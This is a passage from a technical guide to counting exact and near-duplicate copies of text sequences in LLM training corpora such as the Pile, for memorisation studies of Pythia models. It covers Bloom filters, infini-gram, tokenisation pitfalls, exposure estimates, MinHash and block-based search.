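The last answer is a false positive. False negatives can't happen, because adding an item sets all its bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0. The filter also can't count copies, because adding an item again sets the same bits to 1 and leaves the filter unchanged.

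The false positive rate depends on how full the filter is. With m bits, k hash functions and M different items, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kM/m). A false positive needs k bits that are all 1, so

false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kM/m))^k.

With 14 bits per item, the best choice is about 10 hash functions, and the formula gives 0.12%.

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built a filter of the Pile with about 14 bits per item. It is 27 GB, about 3% of the text's size, so it fits in the memory of a modest server. In a test on newspaper articles written after the Pile, they measured a false positive rate of 0.07%. Reducing their target rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase the filter's size to about 36 GB.

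The items are tiles of 50 characters. The program cuts the corpus into tiles that don't overlap, but it checks every stretch of 50 characters in the query, because a tile could start anywhere in it. If the tiles were four characters long and the corpus were "abcdefghijkl", the filter would hold "abcd", "efgh" and "ijkl". A search for "cdef" would find nothing, even though the corpus contains it, while a search for "cdefghi" would find "efgh". With 50-character tiles, a query copied from the corpus is certain to contain a complete tile only if it is at least 99 characters long, one less than the length of two tiles.

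This makes the filter awkward for memorisation studies. A 32-token sequence from the Pile's mathematics exercises has only about 40 characters, too few for the filter to check. A 32-token sequence of 140 characters from a web page contains one or two complete tiles, so a match confirms only part of it. The filter also checks 91 stretches of 50 characters in that sequence, and each can produce a false positive. If these errors are independent, 6% to 9% of sequences of this length that are absent from the Pile would produce at least one false positive.

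Longer texts are much easier to check. If a text is in the Pile, its matches come exactly 50 characters apart, and a long chain of false positives at that spacing is very unlikely. Marone and Van Durme used a rule based on chains of matches. In a small test set, it correctly separated all the Pile texts from the newer newspaper articles. The filter took 15 milliseconds per document, compared with 11 seconds for an ordinary full-text search engine.

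Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, built a different filter of the Pile. They were studying methods that try to tell from a model's output whether a text was in its training data, and they wanted to measure how much the Pile's held-out documents overlap with its training set. Their filter holds every n-gram of words, including overlapping ones, so it has no gaps between tiles. They split it into two halves, each with a false positive rate of 0.6%. An n-gram counts as a match if it matches either half, so the combined rate is about 1.2%.

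On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training set. The figure was 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub. Because all these documents were held out, finding most of a sequence's 7-grams in the training set is poor evidence that the whole sequence is there. But if even one 7-gram is missing from the filter, the Pile doesn't contain the sequence in that exact wording.

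### Hashing and counting whole documents

Hashing can also find copies of entire documents. Elazar and colleagues used a hash function called MD5 to give each document in the Pile a 16-byte code. The codes for the whole corpus would fit in 3.4 GB. They found 139 million duplicated documents, about 66% of the corpus, and the most frequent document had around 3,800 copies. To check whether different documents had received the same code, the researchers repeated the analysis with another random seed, and none of the counts changed.

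The method counts only identical documents, so it misses passages that different documents share. Changing one character gives a document a completely different code, so the count also misses near-duplicates. In C4, which has no identical documents, Elazar and colleagues found groups of pages from a phone lookup site that differed mainly in the phone number.

For phrases, they used Elasticsearch, a search engine that lists the documents in which each word occurs, to count the documents that contain a phrase. This count can be lower than the number of times the phrase appears.

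| Tool | Unit matched | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Llama 2 tokens | Count | Misses matches that start or end inside a token |
| Infini-gram mini | Bytes | Count | Includes matches inside longer words |
| Koala | Words and punctuation | Count per corpus | Too low for the standard Pile |
| Rusty-DAWG | Pythia tokens | Count | Misses matches that start or end inside a token |
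| 5-gram table | 5 tokens | Count of each 5-gram | Gives only an upper limit for longer sequences |
| Marone and Van Durme's filter | 50 characters | Yes or no | False positives; can miss text under 99 characters |
| Duan and colleagues' filter | n-grams of words | Yes or no | False positives, about 1.2% |
| Elasticsearch | Words and phrases | Number of documents | Ignores repeats within a document |
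| MD5 hashes | Whole documents | Number of identical documents | Misses copies with any change |

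## Why exact counts of the same text differ

Suppose a researcher looks up one sentence in infini-gram, infini-gram mini and a tokengrams index of the Pile, and gets counts of 3, 5 and 4. All three can be correct, because the programs may divide the text differently, the indexes may hold different versions of the Pile, and some copies may differ from the query in ways a reader would not notice. The number of times a Pythia model processed the sentence may differ from all three counts.

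### Tokens and their boundaries

A token index stores text as numbers and counts a copy only if every number matches. One word can have several numbers. The software developer Simon Willison shows that an OpenAI tokeniser encodes "The" as 464 and "the" with a space in front as 262.

An exact search can miss copies of a text that have no space in front. Llama 2's tokeniser, which infini-gram uses for the Pile's training set, treats a query as if a space came before it. According to Infini-gram's documentation, a search for "a" therefore counts the token for "a" with a space in front, not the letter. Most words in running text follow a space, but a word after a line break, a bracket or an opening quotation mark does not, and it usually gets a different token. If the Pile held five copies of "The cake is a lie", three after a space and two after an opening quotation mark, a search for the sentence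 would return 3.

In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, an opening square bracket in a real prompt became token 518 when a program encoded that part of the prompt separately, and token 29961 when it encoded the whole prompt at once.

GPT-2's tokeniser treats the start of a string as having no space in front, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on the EleutherAI model whose tokeniser Pythia uses. A GPT-2 query for "the cake is a lie" therefore finds few copies in the middle of sentences unless the researcher types a space before "the". The paper describes Pythia's tokeniser as treating spaces consistently, but software settings can change this, so it helps to check the first token before searching. A code comment on GitCode suggests encoding "Hi" and "my darling" separately, joining the results, and comparing them with the tokens for "Hi my darling". If they match,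 the tokeniser adds the missing space itself.

The simplest fix is to drop the first word of the query. A researcher who needs the whole sentence can search for both versions as token IDs and add the counts, since no copy matches both.

Cuts inside a word cause a similar problem. The memorised sequences on the published Pythia list start wherever a training block starts, and they can start or end partway through a word. "Schwarzenegger" is one token for GPT-2 and five for Pythia. If a Pythia sequence ends at "Schwarz" and a researcher turns it into text to search a GPT-2 index, the count can be zero even though the text is there, because the index stores the full name as a single token, which "Schwarz" doesn't match. Trimming the query to whole words fixes this, though the shorter query may have a few more matches than the full sequence.

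Turning tokens into text and back can change the tokens, even with a single tokeniser. An emoji, for example, can span several tokens. If the sequence starts partway through the emoji, decoding produces a replacement character (�), and encoding that character gives tokens that weren't in the original. Submitting the token IDs directly avoids the problem, but only if the index uses the same tokeniser.

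These errors are easy to spot, because a phrase can't occur more often than a shorter phrase inside it. If "the cake is a li" has fewer matches than "the cake is a lie", the cut inside the last word caused the error.

Tokenisers also differ in how many tokens they need. Infini-gram has two public indexes of the Pile's validation set, both with the same 214,670 documents. One contains 393.8 million Llama 2 tokens and the other 383.3 million GPT-2 tokens. The GPT-2 total is exactly 214,670 higher than the figure in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, which is one separator for each document. Without the separators, the totals are:

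| Tokeniser | Tokens in the validation set | Average length of the text in 32 Pythia tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 393,554,450 | 36.7 tokens |
| GPT-2 | 383,111,734 | 35.8 tokens |
| Pythia | 342,887,807 | 32 tokens |

A sequence of 32 Llama 2 tokens covers only about as much text as 28 Pythia tokens, and shorter passages tend to have more copies. The difference between tokenisers depends on the source of the text. Pythia's tokeniser needs 23% fewer tokens than GPT-2's for GitHub and PubMed Central, but almost exactly as many for Pile-CC.

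Infini-gram mini avoids token boundaries because Xu and colleagues indexed the raw bytes of the text. A query can start or end anywhere, so a search finds a sentence after a space, a quotation mark or a line break. Every token match is also a byte match, so the byte count is at least as high as the token count on the same corpus. The byte count can be too high, because a search for "the cake is a lie" also finds "the cake is a lien".

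### Punctuation, spaces and line breaks

Byte search doesn't help when the characters themselves differ. Many characters that look the same on a page have more than one digital form:

| Character | One form | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe | Straight, 1 byte | Curly, 3 bytes |
| é | One character, 2 bytes | "e" plus a separate accent, 3 bytes |
| Space | Ordinary, 1 byte | Non-breaking, 2 bytes |
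| Line break | Line feed, 1 byte | Carriage return and line feed, 2 bytes |

A single small difference in the text can exclude a copy from an exact count. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count sentences from novels and lists punctuation, curly quotes and moved line breaks as reasons why reprints go uncounted. Infini-gram's searches are also case-sensitive, so they miss copies with different capitalization.

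Searching for several versions and adding the counts recovers some of these copies. A sentence with two apostrophes and a pair of quotation marks has 16 possible combinations of straight and curly marks. But most documents use one style throughout, so two searches, one for each style, should find most of the copies.

Pythia's tokeniser has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Changing the indentation of a line of code from four spaces to eight can therefore replace one token with another, and every sequence that includes the indentation then stops matching.

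Two correct programs can return very different counts for rows of spaces. If the text has a row of 240 spaces and the query is 32 spaces, a byte index finds 209 matches, one at every position where the query fits. If Pythia's tokeniser always takes the longest token available, the row becomes ten tokens of 24 spaces, while the query becomes one token of 24 and one of 8. An index of Pythia tokens then finds no matches in the row.

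### Longer sequences

A longer sequence has more places where a copy can differ. Nik Khah tested this with twelve passages from the middle of six novels, lengthening each passage from 6 words to 40, one word at a time, and counting its occurrences at each length. The test used OLMo-mix, the training corpus of the OLMo-2 models, rather than the Pile.

Most counts stayed steady as the search passage grew to 40 words, and Nik Khah takes this as evidence that the matches come from complete copies of the books. For a minority of passages, the count fell by a factor of about ten at some point past 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting. One count fell to zero by the tenth word. A 140-word paragraph usually returned zero, even though the books were in the corpus. Nik Khah therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

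Differences shared by many copies can explain the sudden drops. For example, a line break in one edition of a novel recurs in every copy of that edition, so all those copies stop matching at once when the query reaches the break. If copies instead differed at random, with a 1% chance of a difference at each token, 72% of them would still match at 32 tokens and 53% at 64, and the count would fall gradually.

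Twelve passages from old novels are too few to give a rate for the Pile, and novels exist in unusually many editions. But the lengths tested matter for memorisation studies, because 32 tokens of web text is roughly 25 words, about where the first drops occurred. A 32-extractable sequence with its opening is 64 tokens, which is longer than anything in the word-by-word test. A researcher can repeat the test on each candidate by counting its first 16, 32, 48 and 64 tokens. If the count drops sharply, for example from 40 at 32 tokens to 2 at 48, the lost matches are worth reading because they may be copies with a small change.

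### Different versions of the text

Two indexes can also disagree because they contain different documents. This is true even of infini-gram's own indexes of the Pile. The public one has 383.3 billion tokens, while the one Liu and colleagues used in their experiments has 360 billion.

The smaller index excludes training documents that overlapped heavily with the Pile's validation and test sets, so that predictions could be tested on text the index didn't contain. A document was removed if at least 80% of its 13-grams, compared in lower case, also occurred in those sets. This removed 1,296,376 of the 210,607,728 documents, or 0.6%. Most were from GitHub, which lost 5.3% of its documents.

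These removals probably don't explain the whole gap in tokens. The smaller index has 6% fewer tokens, and to account for all of them, the discarded documents would have to average about 18,000 tokens each, ten times the Pile's average. Three quarters of the discarded documents were GitHub files, and source code files are rarely that long.

A filter with a removal rate of only 0.6% can still reduce the count of a particular sequence to zero, because it keeps or removes identical documents together. If a code file has 30 identical copies in the training set and one in the validation set, the filter removes all 30 training copies, and a sequence found only in that file drops from 30 copies to zero.

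The public index is unfiltered, and its size is consistent with that of the corpus Pythia's developers used. On the validation set, Pythia's tokeniser produces 87.1% as many tokens as Llama 2's. Applying that ratio to the public index gives about 334 billion tokens, the figure Biderman and colleagues report for the standard Pile. A researcher can check which index a program is searching by sending an empty query, which should return a total of 383,299,322,520 tokens for the public training index.

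Infini-gram's public service has no index of the deduplicated Pile. Counts from its standard index are too high for Pythia's "-deduped" models whenever deduplication removed some copies, so studying those models requires a separate index of the deduplicated text.

### From count to exposure

Even a perfect count of the right corpus differs from the number of times a model saw the text in training. A count from the standard Pile already includes the extra copies that Gao and colleagues added, so multiplying it by the source's number of epochs would count the repetition twice.

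The number of times a model processed a text in training depends on the number of passes over the corpus as well as the number of copies. The standard Pythia models stopped before the end of their corpus and processed each copy 0.90 times on average, while the "-deduped" models stopped partway through a second pass and averaged 1.45 times.

Some copies are also cut in two. prakharg24 (2023), in *Batch Viewer : Why Sequence Length 2049?*, asked on GitHub how the Pythia team had divided its training text. Hailey Schoelkopf, one of Pythia's authors, replied that the team had tokenised the documents, shuffled them, joined them end to end and cut the result into windows. The cuts ignore document boundaries. Each window has 2,049 tokens so that the model can make 2,048 predictions, one for each token after the first.

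A sequence of L tokens can start at any point in a window, and a cut falls inside it if it starts in the last L − 1 positions. The chance of a cut is therefore about (L − 1)/2,049. Combined with the number of passes, this gives the average number of times a model processes each copy in one piece:

| Length of sequence | Chance of a cut | Standard models | "-deduped" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 1.5% | 0.88 | 1.43 |
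| 64 tokens | 3.1% | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| 100 tokens | 4.8% | 0.85 | 1.38 |

A cut doesn't always matter much. If it falls after the fifth token of 64, the model still processes the other 59 together.

The averages are also less useful for rare sequences, since a single copy is either in the part that the model processed or it isn't. If a sequence has five copies in separate documents, the chance that a standard model processed all five is 58%. The model certainly processed each memorised sequence on the published list at least once, because the list comes from the training blocks. A control sequence from elsewhere in the Pile could have a count of 1 even though the model never processed it. Taking the controls from the training blocks as well removes this difference.

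The training blocks also let a researcher count how often a model had seen a sequence by a given snapshot. According to Schoelkopf, item j of the batch at step k is window k × 1,024 + j in the preshuffled files. The researcher can find every match in those files, work out which window it is in, and leave out those that come after the snapshot. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how Pythia models handle common and rare tokens, takes its token frequencies from the models' training data in their own vocabulary, which avoids converting between tokenisers.

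### Can an exact count be too high?

An exact count can understate exposure because, as Nik Khah points out, it misses reprints with different formatting. But it can also overstate exposure, so Khah's claim that it "understates exposure, never overstates it" is too strong. A sentence whose only copy is in the tenth of the Pile that the model wasn't trained on has a count of 1 but an exposure of zero.

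Repetitive text can inflate the count much more. Here are three sequences of 32 tokens, each with an exact count of 60:

| Sequence | Documents | Copies that don't overlap | Tokens covered by the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence quoted once in each of 60 articles | 60 | 60 | 1,920 |
| A message that occurs 60 times in one log file | 1 | 60 | 1,920 |
| 32 dashes, in one row of 91 dashes | 1 | 2 | 91 |

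A row of 91 dashes, each one token, contains 60 matches for a sequence of 32 dashes, because a match can start at any of the first 60 positions. During training, the model makes at most 91 predictions on this row, compared with 1,920 on 60 separate quotations of a 32-token passage, so calling the row 60 exposures would be misleading.

Matches of a sequence can overlap only if the sequence ends with the same tokens it begins with. Ordinary sentences rarely do, but dashes, blank space, tables of zeros and repeated lines of code often do. To remove overlapping matches, a program can go through the matches in order and keep each one only if it starts after the last kept match ends.

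The model sees the log file's message 60 times if it reads the whole file and no cut falls inside a copy. But most of these copies come after another copy in the same window, so the model can predict them by repeating the earlier text, without having memorised the message. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this ability in five Pythia models, using prompts in which a short run of tokens recurred, and all but the smallest chose the right next token at least 92.9% of the time. Sixty copies in one file therefore probably contribute less to memorisation than 60 copies in separate articles.

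The document numbers that infini-gram returns with its matches show when many matches come from the same document. A sequence that appears 60 times in one document needs a closer look before it goes into a group of frequent sequences.

These differences have little effect on Nik Khah's results. Sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of novels seldom overlap with themselves, and few documents probably repeat them many times. Unread text and cuts reduce the Pythia models' exposure to these sentences by about a tenth on average. The study's main analysis uses the rank order of the sentences, so a similar reduction for every sentence has little effect on it. For a collection that includes source code and web pages, the overcounts could matter more than the missed reprints.

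### False zeros

A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. Infini-gram's developers don't guarantee that their public service will always be available or process every query successfully. When a query fails, the response contains an error message instead of a count. A program may treat the missing count as zero, which is a plausible result for a rare sequence. The code for infini-gram's web page on Hugging Face avoids this by displaying the error message where the count would be. It also stops with an error if the service doesn't respond within ten seconds.

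Nik Khah guards against false zeros by starting every batch of searches with a phrase that is certain to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", from the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. If its count is zero, the program saves no results. This check detects when the service is down and may detect a wrongly named index, but it can't detect a failure halfway through a batch, so it makes sense to repeat the search at the end and check every response for an error message.

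Testing with a known sentence also can't catch errors specific to another query. Infini-gram treats the capitalised words AND and OR as instructions to combine searches, and many software licences contain the phrase "EXPRESS OR IMPLIED". If a researcher submits such a passage as text, infini-gram counts every place that matches the text on either side of OR, which can be far more than the number of copies of the passage. With AND, it may only estimate how often the two parts occur near each other, and the estimate can be zero even when matches exist. Submitting the passage as a list of token IDs prevents both errors.

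A candidate taken from the Pile occurs there at least once, so a count of zero in a complete index indicates an error, such as a failed query, a changed first token or an index of the wrong version.

The exception is a sequence that runs from the end of one document into the beginning of the next. Schoelkopf wrote that a special token separates the documents in Pythia's training text, but several users found no such tokens in the released files of the deduplicated Pile. One of them later wrote that the training runs had apparently not used any. Without separators, a sequence from a training block can include the end of a recipe and the start of a court opinion. Infini-gram keeps documents separate, so it would correctly return zero for such a sequence. The average document in the standard Pile has about 1,590 Pythia tokens, so at most 4% of 64-token sequences should cross a boundary. If many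 more than 4% have a count of zero, the search probably has an error.

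## How to search for near-duplicates

Finding the altered copies that an exact count misses requires a measure of how much two passages differ, a limit on that difference, and a search method that doesn't compare the query with every passage in the corpus.

### Measuring the difference

Most studies use one of three measures. The table applies them to altered versions of "they said that the cake is a lie", with one token per word:

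| Altered version | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance | Jaccard similarity of 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| they said that the pie is a lie | 1 | 1 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| they said that the big cake is a lie | 4 | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| the cake is a lie they said that | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length have different tokens:

H(S, T) = the number of positions i, from 1 to L, at which S[i] ≠ T[i].

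It works well for replacements, but an inserted word shifts every later word by one position. The version with "big" has nine words, and both its first eight and its last eight are at distance 4 from the original.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one sequence into the other, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. A program computes it by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i tokens of S and the first j tokens of T. The edges are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and every other entry is

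D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c,

where c is 0 if S[i] = T[j] and 1 if not. For two sequences of 100 tokens, the table has about 10,000 entries, while the Hamming distance takes only 100 comparisons.

Some studies compute Levenshtein distance over characters instead of tokens, which gives larger numbers. Changing "cake" to "pie" is one edit in tokens but three in characters. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* uses characters so that identical text has a distance of zero even when it is tokenised differently. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) refers to single-character edits in its main text but defines the distance over tokens in its methods section. Only the token definition fits its numbers, since it treats a distance of 10 as a change to 10% of a 100-token sequence.

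Jaccard similarity compares the sets of n-grams in two texts:

J(A, B) = (number of n-grams in both) / (number of n-grams in either).

The original sentence has seven 2-grams. The "pie" version keeps five of them and adds two, so J is 5/9. Unlike a distance, J is higher for more similar texts. It ignores where the n-grams are, so the rearranged sentence scores highest in the table, even though it takes the most edits to undo. The usual version of J also ignores repeats, so a row of 3 dashes and a row of 300 have a similarity of 1. Multi-set Jaccard similarity counts each repeat and gives them 2/299.

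Shilov and colleagues checked which measures best match the effect of altered copies on memorisation. Levenshtein distance matched this effect well when tokens were replaced, inserted or shuffled. The Jaccard similarity of single tokens did not change when tokens were shuffled. The similarity of 13-grams fell to nearly zero after most kinds of change, including some that left much of the effect on memorisation intact.

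### MinHash and banding

The documents in the standard Pile make about 22 quadrillion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997 and the Pythia team used for deduplication, finds pairs with a high Jaccard similarity without comparing them all:

1. Collect the n-grams of each document.
2. Apply a hash function to every n-gram and keep only the smallest result.
3. Repeat this with other hash functions. The list of smallest results is the document's signature.
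4. Cut each signature into b bands of r numbers.
5. Treat two documents as a possible match if they have the same r numbers in at least one band.
6. Compute the actual similarity of the possible matches.

The method works because two documents get the same smallest result with probability J. A random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest result to any n-gram in the two documents combined. If that n-gram is in both documents, their results agree, and otherwise they don't. All r numbers in a band therefore agree with probability J^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b. This gives

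probability of a possible match = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Lee and colleagues used 5-grams of words and 9,000 hash functions, in 450 bands of 20 (their paper swaps the letters b and r). With these settings, the formula gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of a possible match |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.66 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | practically 100% |

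The method kept a pair only if its actual Jaccard similarity and its edit similarity were both above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. Running the method on C4 used about 41.5 kWh of electricity, with settings chosen to miss very few near-duplicates.

This is a good way to remove near-identical documents, but a poor way to count copies of a passage. Suppose two documents of 1,000 tokens have one 100-token passage in common and nothing else. Each document has 996 5-grams, and the passage contains 96 of them, so

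J = 96 / (996 + 996 − 96) = 0.05.

MinHash has practically no chance of finding this pair, even though the passage is identical in both.

Cutting the corpus into short passages first doesn't solve the problem. Take two 100-token passages that differ by four well-spaced replacements. Each has 96 5-grams, and each replacement breaks the five that contain it, which leaves 76 in common:

J = 76 / (96 + 96 − 76) = 0.66.

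The pair has about a 9% chance of becoming a possible match, and even then it would fail the 0.8 threshold, although its edit similarity is 0.96. If the four replacements were adjacent, they would change only eight 5-grams, and the pair would pass with a similarity of 0.85.

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) tested how well document-level MinHash finds passages. Half of its 2,000 queries for each corpus contained a lightly edited passage from the corpus, about half a page long, surrounded by unrelated text. The other half resembled a document in the corpus but shared no long passage with it. MinHash scored a random query of the first kind higher than a random query of the second kind 69% of the time for web pages, but only 36% of the time for Wikipedia, which is worse than guessing. These results are close to the worst case because the second kind of query was designed to mislead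 measures of overall similarity.

### Looking up blocks in an exact index

A copy with only a few changes still contains long unchanged runs, and an exact index can find those. Suppose the sequence has 100 tokens and the limit is four replacements:

1. Cut the sequence into five blocks of 20 tokens.
2. Look up each block and list every position where it occurs.
3. Work out where the whole copy would start. If the third block, tokens 41 to 60, occurs at position p, the copy would start at p − 40.
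4. Fetch 100 tokens from that point and compute their Hamming distance from the sequence.
5. Keep the passages at distance 4 or less, and count each starting position once, since several blocks may lead to the same copy.

This finds every copy within the limit. Each replacement changes a token in only one block, so four replacements can change at most four of the five blocks. At least one block is intact, and the index lists every place where it occurs. In general, a search that allows k replacements needs k + 1 blocks.

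The proof also covers insertions and deletions. A deletion damages one block, and an insertion damages at most one. Four edits of any kind therefore leave at least one block intact, but they can move it up to four tokens from its expected place. So the program has to fetch four extra tokens on each side, for a total of 108, and look for the stretch with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the sequence.

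Allowing insertions and deletions makes counting harder. A stretch of text that starts one token after the start of an exact copy and ends two tokens after its end is three edits away from the sequence. A single exact copy therefore gives 41 overlapping stretches within four edits, and the program should count them as one occurrence.

The count is complete for the chosen limit and index if the program reads every match. At infini-gram's average of 13 milliseconds per query, the five lookups take 65 milliseconds per sequence, or about 1.8 hours for 100,000 sequences. Reading the matches adds time, depending on how common the blocks are.

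The block counts often let the program skip most of the reading. Each exact copy adds one to the count of every block, and each near-duplicate within the limit adds one to the count of at least one block. If a sequence has an exact count of 3 and its five blocks have counts of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, it has at most one near-duplicate within four edits. If all five counts are 3, it has none.

The method becomes harder to use as the limit rises:

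| Edits allowed | Blocks | Shortest block in 100 tokens | Shortest block in 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 33 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Nine tokens are too few to identify a passage. In the corpora Lee and colleagues examined, repeats shorter than 10 tokens accounted for 90% of all tokens. If a block were a stock phrase such as "select the forum that you want to visit", the program would have to fetch and compare around 180,000 passages, nearly all of them false matches. For a 32-token sequence, this problem arises with as few as four edits.

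A researcher can keep the 20-token blocks and accept that the search will miss some copies. If ten replacements fall at random among 100 tokens, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the five blocks is intact. Looking up all 81 overlapping runs of 20 tokens raises the chance to 81%. These lookups take about a second per sequence, and the resulting count is a lower bound on the number of copies with ten edits.

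*Retracing the Past* (2025) uses a similar method to check whether text from a language model matches its training data. The program searches infini-gram for selected pieces of the text and finds the longest run of text that each retrieved document shares with the model's output. To find matching segments of 50 tokens, it then extends this run in both directions until it reaches a limit of 0, 5 or 10 mismatches. To be sure of finding every segment with ten mismatches, the program would have to look up blocks of four tokens, so its results for the looser limits are lower bounds.

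Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*, object that methods of this kind don't guarantee accuracy and have many settings that are hard to tune. This is a fair criticism of searches that look up only selected pieces. The five-block search has a guarantee, but only for up to four edits.

### Indexes built for near-duplicates

*Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) applies MinHash to every sequence in a corpus rather than to whole documents. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 sequences, far too many to store individually. But overlapping sequences often have the same smallest hash, so one record can represent many of them.

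Suppose a hash function gives the words of "they said that the cake is a lie" the values 5, 8, 3, 7, 1, 6, 4 and 2. The smallest value belongs to "cake", so every sequence that contains "cake" has the same smallest hash, 1. One record covers all of them. The program then treats the text on each side of "cake" in the same way, and stops when a piece is shorter than a chosen minimum length t. With t = 4, "they said that the" needs one more record and "is a lie" is too short. Two records therefore cover all 15 sequences of four or more tokens. For a text of n different tokens, the expected number of records is

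2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1.

The program computes the query's smallest hash under each of k hash functions and retrieves the matching records. It then finds the sequences whose smallest hashes match the query's for at least a fraction θ of the k functions. Common tokens have very long lists of records, so the program reads the short lists first and checks the long ones only for texts that could still reach the threshold. Finally, it merges overlapping results so that each stretch of text counts once.

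Peng and colleagues indexed the Pile on a machine with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. With a minimum length of 100 tokens, the index was about 100 GB per hash function. With 32 hash functions it would be 3.2 TB, somewhat larger than infini-gram's index. Searching for sequences of 32 tokens requires a lower minimum length, which by the formula above would make the index about three times as large.

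The search finds every sequence whose estimated similarity to the query reaches the threshold. The estimate can be wrong, so the results miss some near-duplicates and include some false matches. For example, with 32 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8, a sequence must agree with the query on at least 26 of them, and one with a true similarity of 0.85 has about a 19% chance of being missed.

The method also compares sets of single tokens, so it can't distinguish a copy from a passage with the same tokens in another order. It's best to check each result with Levenshtein distance.

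Zhang and colleagues' index accounts for repeated tokens and is up to 30% smaller than that of an earlier method that also did so. But because it covers sequences of every length, it needs far more records than an index with a minimum sequence length. Their ten-token example needs 13 records for a single hash function, so an index of the whole Pile would be very large.

FindMyText, from July 2026, uses a sample of the hashes in each document. It hashes every run of five words, slides a window over six consecutive hashes, and keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. Two texts that share ten consecutive words always share a fingerprint. It then looks for chains of matching fingerprints that are close together and have nearly the same spacing in both texts. This excludes documents that use many of the same phrases in different places.

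Olsen and colleagues indexed 171 million web pages in under two hours, using about 570 processor-hours, and a search took 373 milliseconds. In the test where MinHash did badly, the chains separated the two kinds of query almost perfectly. They were less reliable for shorter passages. With a minimum length of 500 characters, about a quarter of a page, a threshold low enough to find 99% of the passages accepted so many false matches that it was no better than guessing.

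A 100-token sequence of web text has only about 440 characters, so FindMyText is better suited to longer excerpts. It returns a scored ranking of documents rather than a count. The number of documents above a chosen score could be a rough lower bound on the number of copies, since one document may contain several.

### Scanning a sample

The most direct method is to compare the sequence with every passage in part of the corpus and scale up the count. Shilov and colleagues did this for 300 sequences in SlimPajama, a web-based corpus of 627 billion tokens. Their program moved a 100-token window through the text one token at a time. To save computation, it kept a running count of the tokens the window shared with each sequence, and computed the Levenshtein distance only when that count was at least 50.

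This shortcut misses no near-duplicates at the limit of 50 edits, because 50 edits leave at least 50 of the 100 tokens unchanged. The fixed window distorts some distances, however. If a copy has one extra token in the middle, a 100-token window leaves out a token at one end, so the distance is 2 instead of 1. The program let each token of the corpus belong to at most one near-duplicate, which prevents double counting.

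The researchers scanned 5% of the corpus, which took 96 hours on 80 processors, and multiplied the counts by 20 to estimate totals for the whole corpus. At the same speed, scanning the entire standard Pile for 300 sequences would take roughly 90,000 processor-hours. The method needs no index and works for any distance, but it's too slow to check thousands of candidates.

Scaling up also requires the near-duplicates to be spread evenly through the corpus. SlimPajama's documents were in random order, and the positions of the exact copies supported this assumption. If a sequence has 3,000 near-duplicates in separate documents, a 5% sample will contain about 150, and the scaled-up estimate will typically be within about 8% of the true number. If it has only five, the sample has a 77% chance of containing none, and otherwise the estimate will be at least 20. Sampling is therefore useful for frequent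 sequences and for averages over many sequences, but it can't show that a particular sequence is rare.

In an earlier study, *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) took 2,000 repeated sequences from the Pile without its copyrighted parts, each 100 tokens long, and looked for others within a Hamming distance of 8. They reduced the work by searching only among sequences that themselves occurred at least twice. Their counts are therefore lower bounds, as they point out, and could be far too low for templates. If 500 web pages fill in the same form with different names and dates, each version may occur only once, and the search would then miss all of them.

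### Choosing a threshold

A near-duplicate count depends on the chosen threshold, and the same number can mean very different things for different measures. The table shows the similarity of two 100-token sequences after evenly spaced replacements, assuming that all the tokens are different:

| Replacements | Edit similarity | Jaccard, single tokens | Jaccard, 5-grams | Jaccard, 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
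| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0 |

For a 100-token document, a similarity threshold of 0.8 allows 20 replaced tokens when measured by edit similarity, 11 by overlap of single tokens, two by overlap of 5-grams and none by overlap of 13-grams. SlimPajama's deduplication removed documents with a 13-gram similarity above 0.8, so one changed word in the middle of a 100-token near-duplicate could prevent its removal.

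Loosening the threshold can only add matches, sometimes many. Peng and colleagues searched OpenWebText for 100 sequences that GPT-2 had generated. They found no matches at a threshold of 1, but an average of 13 per sequence at 0.7.

The threshold also affects which sequences count as absent from the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a sequence as part of the training data if the data contain a sequence of the same length within a distance ε of it. A sequence with an exact count of zero can therefore still count as present, and raising ε can change its status from absent to present.

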